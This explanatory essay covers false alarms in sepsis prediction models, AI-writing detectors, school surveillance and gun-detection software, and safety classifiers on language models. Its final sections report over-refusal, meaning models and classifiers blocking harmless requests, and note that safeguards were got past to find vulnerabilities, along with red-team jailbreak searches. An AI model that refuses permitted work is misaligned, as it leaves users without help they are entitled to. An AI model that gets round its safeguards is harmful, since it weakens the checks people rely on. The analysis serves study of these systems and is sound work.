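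Researchers who studied a rival system called TREWS wrote that staff typically respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. Ignored alerts reduce the number of cases an alarm can help with:

share of cases acted on = share of cases flagged × share of alerts answered

The formula assumes that staff answer true and false alerts equally often. If staff answered 45% of alerts, a model that flags 60% of sepsis cases would then lead to action in 27% of all sepsis cases. If they answered 6%, it would lead to action in under 4%.

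Staff evaluated almost 90% of TREWS's alerts, more than half of them within an hour. Fewer false alarms may not be the reason, because systems also vary in who receives an alert and whether that person has to reply. The University of California San Diego built COMPOSER partly to avoid alarm fatigue. The system labels a case "indeterminate" if it is too unlike the patients in its training data, which its developers had earlier reported cut false alarms by 75%. In use, it sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses closed only 5.9% of them without giving a response, and their behaviour stayed steady over five months.

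Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgment. It can lead a doctor to act on a wrong alert, or to overlook a sick patient because no alert came. To measure it, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

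High reliability encourages this bias because checking a reliable system rarely finds anything. If an alarm catches 99 of every 100 sepsis cases, a nurse who also examines patients without alerts will almost never find a missed case. The nurse has other work and may reasonably stop looking, and then nobody examines the one patient in those 100 whom the alarm missed. Staff can also trust an unreliable system. Kamran and colleagues point out that if clinicians at Michigan had relied on the first Epic model, the 80% of sepsis patients it failed to flag in time might have gone without prompt monitoring and treatment.

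### How a useful alarm spoils its own data

When a doctor acts on a correct warning and prevents the illness, the record shows a warning followed by no illness, which looks like a false alarm. Suppose ten patients have the same pattern of pulse, blood pressure and test results, and eight would develop sepsis without early treatment. Engineers trained the model before the hospital had an alarm, so it correctly gives each patient an 80% risk. The hospital then switches on an alarm with a threshold of 50%. Doctors treat all ten patients early and prevent six of the eight cases.

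| | Before the alarm | With the alarm | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the pattern | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alerts | none | 10 | none |
| Patients treated early | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Patients who develop sepsis | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Risk a model would learn from these records | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The alarm was right about eight patients, but its recorded precision is 20%, so a manager might switch it off. If engineers instead retrain the model on the new records, it assigns the pattern a 20% risk and stops sending alerts. If doctors have come to rely on the alarm, they then treat none of the next ten patients early, and eight develop sepsis. Retraining on those eight cases would restore the alerts.

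Treatment removes records that would confirm the forecast, unlike the loop in arrest data, where patrols add records that seem to confirm it. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* describes a doctor who gives extra fluids to a high-risk patient and so prevents kidney injury. The training data then links that patient's history to a good outcome. Neither internal nor external validation can detect the resulting bias, because the test records contain the same mislabelled patients.

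A model can learn a misleading pattern from ordinary care, even without an alarm. Chen and colleagues describe how researchers trained a model to predict deaths from pneumonia, and it learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The hospital had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it could have discharged the patients who most needed that treatment.

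Sepsis alarms can also inflate their own measured accuracy. Under Sepsis-3, researchers count a patient as a case only if a clinician ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders for someone who would otherwise have had neither, and if that patient's organs are failing for another reason, researchers will count the false alarm as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that this may have inflated the new Epic model's accuracy. They take some reassurance from sepsis rates, which did not change after the hospitals switched versions. But rates could also stay level if the alarm prevented some cases and added others to the record.

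Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the damage in a simulation published in 2023. As Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains, they wanted to know what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions. They used data from 130,000 admissions to intensive care and models that predicted death or acute kidney injury. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results of three scenarios:

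- A hospital used a mortality model and then retrained it once. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly leaves unflagged.
- A hospital used a kidney injury model and later built a mortality model from the resulting records. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital used both models at the same time. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

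The second scenario matters for hospitals that buy several tools, because one model can spoil the data for another that predicts something else. The losses were simulated, so their size depends on how the researchers assumed care would change. They recommended that hospitals record when a prediction influenced a decision, since most proposed remedies require that information. Developers should also simulate their plans for updating a model at each site before using it there.

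### Effects on mortality

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients treated before two San Diego emergency departments introduced the COMPOSER alarm with 1,152 treated afterwards. Mortality was 9.5% with the alarm, while a statistical model predicted 11.4% without it. The difference of 1.9 percentage points amounts to 22 lives in five months.

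Mortality before COMPOSER was 10.3%, and the observed fall accounts for less than half of the 1.9 points. The rest comes from the statistical model's estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. Only one of the two hospitals saw a significant drop. The study had no comparison group from the same months, and it did not examine patients without sepsis who may have received unnecessary antibiotics. Earlier treatment could plausibly explain a benefit, though, because patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses replied to an alert by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

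A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, reports a larger effect for Epic's model in one health system. Among all inpatients, 1.21% died after staff could see the scores, against an expected 1.82%. Fewer patients than expected received antibiotics, which is reassuring about overtreatment. But the drop in deaths is too large to credit to the alarm alone. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, so cutting all deaths by a third would mean preventing nearly every death among patients with sepsis. The period with visible scores also ran only from August to December, while the comparison period covered more than a year.

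The sepsis alert system TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among sepsis patients it flagged, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The study compared prompt responses with late or absent ones, not patients with and without the software. Clinicians may confirm an alert fastest when the case is clear and the patient easier to treat, and researchers can adjust for such differences only if the records include them. Cleveland Clinic had installed the system at 13 hospitals by September 2025 and was expanding its use (Cleveland Clinic, 2025).

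Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. The largest, SCREEN, took place on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. According to its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the software ran on every ward from the start, but staff saw no alerts at first. Every two months, the researchers switched on the alerts in five more wards, chosen at random. Wards with and without alerts operated at the same time, so a general change such as the arrival of COVID-19 would have affected both.

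HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that, after adjustment, patients on wards with alerts were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. The alarm in this trial, called SCREEN, used a short checklist of breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state rather than machine learning, and both the nurse and the doctor had to acknowledge each alert. The trial is strong evidence that an alarm can save lives, but it doesn't show that a more complex model would save more.

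Most other trials have been too small to detect an effect on deaths. A simple trial would need roughly 4,000 sepsis patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%, the effect estimated for COMPOSER. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* randomised 1,377 patients who were at risk of not receiving the recommended care on time. Paging their doctors raised the share who received it from 17.1% to 22.7%, but mortality was 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without. A trial published in June 2026 tested a language model's feedback on doctors' sepsis care rather than an alarm. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance with treatment standards rose from 70.1% to 82.9%, with no significant effect on 30-day mortality among 301 patients.

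Even the first Epic model did well in one randomised trial, which paired its warning with an automatic message to a pharmacist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises the results for 598 emergency patients with sepsis. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1. The trial did not test the warning without the pharmacist, who may have contributed as much as the model to the faster treatment.

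## Writing detectors, device monitoring and weapon detection in schools

A nurse can check a sepsis alarm by examining the patient, but a teacher has no comparable way to check a flagged essay, because a finished text rarely proves who wrote it. Schools also use software to scan pupils' files and messages for signs of danger, and some use it to search camera footage for guns. Adults can check these alerts more easily, but checking only helps if the result reaches the people responding to the alert.

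### How software scores an essay

Many detectors of AI writing use perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of N words, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Detectors treat low perplexity, which means that a text's words are predictable, as a sign of machine writing because language models tend to choose probable words. Four words with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25% have a perplexity of about 2.8, while four with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 5% and 10% have a perplexity of about 14. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) lists repetition and uniform syntax as other signals, and warns that some detectors often flag human writing that follows a formula. A person with a small vocabulary who relies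 on stock phrases can produce all these signals without AI.

Pangram, a newer commercial detector, is itself a language model. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram divides a text into segments, estimates the probability that AI wrote each one, and labels the whole text as human, AI or something in between.

### Early detectors and non-native writers

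*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays. They wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025). Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

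If the seven detectors had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed on about three essays at most. A second detector would therefore have given a suspicious teacher much less confirmation than it seemed to, because plain prose caused errors in both.

The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, and their writers were probably older than the American children. But changing the wording of the same essays also changed the results. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after it simplified them. The detectors were also easy to evade. When ChatGPT rewrote its own college admission essays in literary language, detection rates fell from as high as 100% to at most 13%.

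OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to the notice on its *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). A much-cited paper from the same year tested 14 tools and found them neither accurate nor reliable, according to Indicator, a publication that has since tested the detector Pangram.

### Lower error rates in newer tests

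Those verdicts no longer hold for the best tools. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one, using about 2,000 human passages and AI versions of them from four language models. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, had error rates close to zero, while the open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's 2025 research summary of the same title.

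The result depends partly on the threshold. In one part of the study, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which weights a percentage point of missed AI text the same as a percentage point of wrongly flagged human text. Suppose one setting catches 99% of AI essays and flags 3% of human ones, while another catches 90% and flags 0.1%. The rule would select the first setting, which would flag 300 of every 10,000 honest essays, compared with 10 for the second. They also show how an institution can decide how many errors of each kind it will tolerate and set the threshold to match.

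Other tests found similarly low false positive rates for some products. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts. The sample was small, however, and a detector with a true false positive rate of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first of seven detectors and GPTZero second. Originality.ai, another commercial product, caught more AI text but also flagged more human text, so a school's choice of detector affects how many honest students it accuses.

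The most relevant evidence for schools comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which ran GPTZero and Pangram on real applicants' essays from before the release of ChatGPT. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI", but they also have a "mixed" label for text that is part human and part AI. Counting "mixed" as AI use and accepting GPTZero's less confident verdicts raised its false positive rate about tenfold. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when "mixed" counted as AI use. A teacher who treats "mixed" as proof of cheating will therefore get many more false positives than one who relies only on the "AI" label.

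### What the tests leave out

Jabarian and Imas took their passages from blogs, consumer reviews, news articles, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where they work. They did not include student essays. Their low average error rates also don't establish whether the tools treat non-native writers fairly.

Most tests compare wholly human text with wholly machine-made text. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors, it counted a "mixed" verdict on AI text as a miss, which is reasonable because none of its passages were mixed. Students' work is often mixed, since many students use software to correct grammar or rephrase a sentence. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) quotes Pangram's advertised accuracy of 99.98% and notes that the company's claim of near-zero false positives applies to the label for fully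 AI-generated text.

Light AI editing can make a detector much more likely to label human writing as AI. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested Originality.ai on Arabic articles written by people, before and after AI models polished them. Its false positive rate was 8% before polishing, but it labelled as AI 88% of the articles polished by two of the models, Mistral and Gemma-3. The labels on polished articles would be false positives at a school that lets students use AI to correct their language, but not at one that bans all AI assistance.

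Even good detectors are hard to check against each other without a reliable record of who wrote each text. The newspaper study ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labeled human and 500 that it had labeled AI. GPTZero classified 490 of the first group as human, but also 108 of the second. One of the two detectors was wrong about each of those 108 articles, and the comparison cannot show which.

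### How students can respond to detectors

Students who expect a false accusation can record their screens while writing or keep dated drafts, which means gathering evidence for an ordinary assignment. They can also avoid permitted grammar tools, whose corrections might trigger a "mixed" label. Some may deliberately write more simply because they think polished prose looks artificial. A detector that relies on perplexity is likely to flag simpler writing more often, as happened when Liang's team simplified the American essays.

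In the same experiment, AI editing made the TOEFL essays look more human, which gives honest students a reason to use the tools that detectors are meant to catch. Companies sell "humanizers", which rewrite text to evade detection. One such company, Undetectable.ai, also offers detection.

These are incentives, and neither tests of detectors nor stories of individual students can show how many students act on them. Researchers could find out by surveying students at schools with and without detectors about how they write, and separating those who had faced an accusation from those who had only heard of one.

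### Software that scans pupils' accounts

The program Gaggle scans the files, messages and emails in pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and nudity. About 1,500 American school districts use it, according to EFF. Suppliers seldom publish false alert rates, so most of what outsiders know comes from districts that kept their own records.

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, introduced Gaggle in November 2023. The Associated Press obtained the district's data through a public records request and analyzed more than 1,200 incidents from a ten-month period (Fortune, 2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. If the rest are counted as useful, about a third of the alerts were useful, a higher share than the first Epic sepsis model achieved at Michigan. However, this count can include minor worries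 as well as emergencies.

The district compared Gaggle with its older filter, which only matched keywords, and told the Lawrence Journal-World that the filter had produced 546,572 detections since Gaggle's launch, most of them false. Gaggle was an improvement but still overwhelmed staff with alerts. Some non-urgent alerts concerned students who had described their struggles in college application essays, which often ask about such experiences.

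In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of the district's enrolment, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. At the district's arts school the share was about one in four, perhaps because its pupils write more fiction and make more images. One pupil there had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

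School officials argue that even a false alarm can do some good. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, said that alerts let her build relationships with students she had not met before. This benefit is plausible, but it depends on having counsellors. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher quoted by Newsday, said that issuing more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counsellors.

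Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation dismisses the figure because the company designed the measure. Even when an alert correctly identifies a suicidal message, we can't tell from it what would have happened otherwise. A more convincing test would compare how self-harm changed in districts that installed the software with how it changed in similar districts that didn't.

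### Effects on trust in Lawrence

In Lawrence, Gaggle removed photographs from art students' accounts as suspected child nudity. Many of the pictures did not break the school's dress code, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance* (2024), and the students got them back only after months of protest. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes how security guards took one student, Morris, out of class for questioning. Because the software had removed the file, she had to work out which photograph was at issue from what was missing, and she later identified it as a portrait of two girls in tank tops.

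The school's student journalists feared that Gaggle, the monitoring software, would expose their sources to the officials they were reporting on, and they also examined what it flagged. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board's spyware renewal leaves student journalists' concerns unresolved* describes a student in crisis who used the word "suicide" in an email to a teacher. Gaggle intercepted the email, and a company representative forwarded it to the school's administration. The teacher never received it, and nobody told the student.

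The alert worked as Gaggle intended, since the administration learned of the danger, but the system also made a silent error. The student had chosen a particular adult to ask for help, and would have seen only that this adult didn't answer. Students who hear of such a case have a reason to stop confiding in teachers by email, which would leave the software fewer warnings to find. Newsday's article reports that LGBTQ+ students face particular risks from surveillance, though supporters of monitoring reply that a school computer is the wrong place for private self-exploration.

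Current and former students sued the district, alleging that it searched everyone's work without suspicion. The district asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the district did not tell the court it had moved to ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring. According to The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit*, the students' lawyers replied that the new supplier continued the same violations "under another name".

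### The cancelled gun alert near Baltimore

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera footage for objects shaped like guns. Omnilert's staff review the detections first and forward those they consider suspicious to the district's safety staff, who validate or cancel the alert. Only a validated alert should lead to a call to the police. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times.

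| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The district's reviewers reached the right decision within two minutes. But the district also sent alerts and cancellations to principals "for awareness purposes". Kenwood's principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The cancellation came in a separate text message. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation, according to a report quoted in The Baltimore Banner. The principal tried to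 reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after talking to police, who had already cleared the grounds.

A correct human review failed to stop the action, as with Discord's bans, which stayed in force after staff had cleared the accounts. Here, the report also reached the police by a second route that bypassed the reviewers. Fifteen people, ten of them in the police department, had received the notification, and a police liaison had helped to cancel it, but the officers who drove to the school didn't know it had been cancelled. The report had also lost its uncertainty as it was passed on, with a possible gun in a picture becoming a person with a weapon. When officers later looked at the picture together, several concluded that the object looked more like a bag, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

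The district could have withheld alerts from principals until its safety staff had reviewed them. In this case that would have delayed the alert by two minutes, which could matter in a real shooting. Showing the cancellation on the alert itself, where anyone who opened the video would see it, would cause less delay. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone views alerts in the same format, and that the district reconsider how many people receive them. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators.

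Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said that the system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology. Superintendent Myriam Rogers said that the program "did what it was supposed to do". These statements reasonably defend the software, which is meant to pass doubtful images to people, but they do little to defend the monitoring system as a whole.

### How often the gun detector is wrong

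The students' lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that the inspector general's findings were narrower. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police. Out of 1,000 flagged objects, about 40 would reach the schools and fewer than one would need the police. Some of the others were replica guns or objects worth inspecting, so an alert that didn't require police was not always a detector error.

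According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun in Allen's case at 90%. If such scores were accurate, nine out of ten alerts with that score would show a gun. Since almost none of the alerts that reached the schools required police, a score of 90% probably overstates the danger, unless most of the other alerts scored far lower. Anyone who shows the score to a principal or an officer should also tell them how often earlier alerts with that score were right.

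The software can also miss guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to detect the attacker's handgun. The student blames the miss on undisclosed limits involving camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility. No court has yet ruled on the suit. If the cameras had no clear view of the gun, a lower detection threshold would have produced more false alarms without preventing the miss.

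Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none, noting that the software detects objects and doesn't use race. But software can produce biased results without race as an input, as the detectors that wrongly flagged African American English did. A proper test would compare false alerts per hour of footage for different groups of students. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software couldn't answer.

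A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School in the same county. Officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

Allen began waiting indoors for his ride after practice because he no longer felt safe outside with a snack or a drink. On November 17, 2026, he and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual officials. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, they want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using such software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. In December 2026, the Maryland Center for School Safety (2025) is due to finish a two-year study of how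 schools should detect weapons and report them quickly to the police.

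## Safety filters on language models

AI companies use software to monitor conversations with their language models for requests that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon. The software has to act before the model answers, so nobody checks the request first, whereas Omnilert's staff check pictures of suspected guns. When the software mistakenly flags a harmless question, the user gets a worse answer or none at all.

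Companies try to prevent misuse of language models by training them to refuse certain requests. They also run separate classifiers that monitor the conversation and can block or redirect a request regardless of how the model would have answered. A company can retrain a classifier without changing the model, but it usually has to retrain the model to correct a refusal the model has learned.

### Refusals learned in training

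Over-refusal is a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a program written in Python. XSTest (2023), an early test, measures this tendency with 250 handwritten prompts of this kind. A model that refuses 50 of them has an over-refusal rate of 20%.

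Lu's team trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused over 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest over 75%. But the models also refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

The researchers explain this by how training on one prompt affects the answers to others. When a model learns to give response y to prompt x, the probability that it gives the same response to another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to a measure of similarity, K:

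ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K compares two prompts and is high when the same adjustments to the model would change its answers to both. Lu and colleagues found high values between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes throughout training, so training the models to refuse the harmful prompts also taught them to refuse the look-alikes. In the smallest model, the probability of a refusal temporarily reached about 10% even for ordinary prompts.

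Their remedy is an extra training stage, before the model learns any refusals, that makes its internal representations of the two kinds of prompt more distinct. They report that this reduced over-refusal and largely preserved safety. XSTest is one of their five tests of over-refusal, but they also used its 250 prompts in the extra training stage, so the other four tests are better evidence.

Anthropic's largest models seem less prone to refusing harmless prompts. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, found that the model itself very rarely refused such prompts on sensitive topics. However, users complained about the classifiers that Anthropic had placed around it.

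### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It released the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of vetted partners under the name Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing one.

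When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. This switch to a less capable model is called a fallback. Developers who had connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal that stated the reason, unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. It admitted it had made the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" so it could release the model sooner. In biology and chemistry, most requests went to Opus 4.8.

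The company was most worried that the model could help a well-funded group develop a new biological weapon. In one exercise, it paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than any of the teams with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

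Six teams are too few to measure the effect precisely. The task was defensive, but a model that could replace scarce expertise would also help an attacker. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for replacing world-class experts in developing new weapons, though it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

A fallback does less harm than a refusal because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic also argues that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Biologists were therefore no worse off than if Anthropic had waited, and people in other fields got a better model sooner.

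### The safety margin and the August update

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. It wanted to stop harmful requests and "dual-use" ones, which could serve either medicine or weapons research. As a safety margin, it also blocked related questions that were very likely harmless. Like the prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia whose software flags flowers, Anthropic foresaw these errors and accepted them.

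*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an observer who mocked the model's refusals by joking that it "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users also reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

To narrow the margin, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, with detailed descriptions of harmless uses. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. It also checked that the retrained classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

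In August, Anthropic announced that in its tests, biology fallbacks, in which a request to Fable 5 goes to another model, had fallen by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, which by then was Opus 5.

If the new classifier caught every harmful or dual-use request that the old one had caught, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were harmless questions. However, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the 85% drop more narrowly, as a drop in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, the figure doesn't show what share of all biology fallbacks were mistakes.

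### How an average can hide one profession

The average fallback rate can be low even when one profession is badly affected, just as the average error rate can be low even when speakers of one dialect are badly affected. In the hypothetical example below, a company handles a million sessions, 2,000 of them from research biologists, and every fallback concerns biology.

| | Sessions | With a fallback at launch | With a fallback after the update |
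|---|---|---|---|
| Research biologists | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,800 (90%) |
| Everyone else | 998,000 | 38,000 (3.8%) | 4,200 (0.4%) |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 39,900 (4.0%) | 6,000 (0.6%) |

At launch, fallbacks occur in 4% of sessions on average, but in 95% of biologists' sessions. The update then cuts fallbacks by 85%, almost entirely among other users, and the biologists' rate falls only to 90%.

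Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". A fallback rate for each profession or type of work would show how far that has changed. Counting by session is also coarse, because a session that falls back on one question counts the same as one that falls back on every question.

### Cybersecurity filters from July to November

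Anthropic loosened its biology filter after launch, but it first had to tighten its cybersecurity filter. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. The American government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both versions of the model worldwide. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government lifted the controls on June 30 and that Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked Amazon's reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic admitted that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

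Users soon complained that the model had become less intelligent. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, outside testers took a day to find the cause. The model had not changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, reversed some of this. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Part of that drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Fable 5.1 still may not write programs that exploit them. The drop therefore includes requests that the old filter had correctly blocked under the old rule. The comparison also appears to start from the stricter filter introduced in July, which would make the improvement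 since launch look larger than it was.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than at launch but gives no percentage for the reduction. It adds that the filter was still more likely to trigger than the one on Opus 5. Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks.

Testing the same model with and without safety filters directly measures how much they reduce its performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, and Fable 5.1, the same model with filters, scored 55.8%. Opus 4.8 completed the tasks on which Fable's cybersecurity filter intervened. The gap of 5.1 percentage points is about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos 5.1 solved, and paddo points out that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Some of the gap may be due to chance, but users without access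 to Mythos could not have measured it.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the model still differs from Mythos 5.2 only in its safeguards, mainly those for biology and cybersecurity. Five months after the first release, professionals in both fields still needed Anthropic's approval to use the model's full abilities.

### Misuse that the filters miss

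Evidence about the misuse that safety filters miss comes mainly from people hired or invited to attack the safeguards. Before Fable 5's release, one outside partner found that the model complied with none of the harmful cybersecurity requests in a single-message test. Other testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on many different requests, and found none. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

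These results show how well the filters resist known testers, but not what share of real misuse gets through, because the company isn't alerted when the filters miss something. Anthropic's August announcement defines false negatives but gives no rate for them before or after the update.

Without such a rate, outsiders can't tell how much of a drop in fallbacks comes from better detection. If the old classifier caught 990 of 1,000 harmful test requests and the new one catches 980, misses have doubled, even if fallbacks fell by 85%. A company could publish both classifiers' results on a fixed set of test requests without revealing the requests. These results would still have limits, since real attackers may behave differently from testers, and training a model against its monitor can make the monitor less informative.

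Looking for misuse that filters missed also takes away some of users' privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all business customers' conversations for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. It promised not to train models on them. Some customers objected, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic let eligible customers opt out until it could offer a system that stores the data on servers they control.

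### The hidden safeguard on AI research

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which applied to requests about building the most advanced language models. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. It did not switch to another model or show a notice. Anthropic disclosed the practice in the original 319-page system card, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Users therefore could not know whether the safeguard had affected a particular answer.

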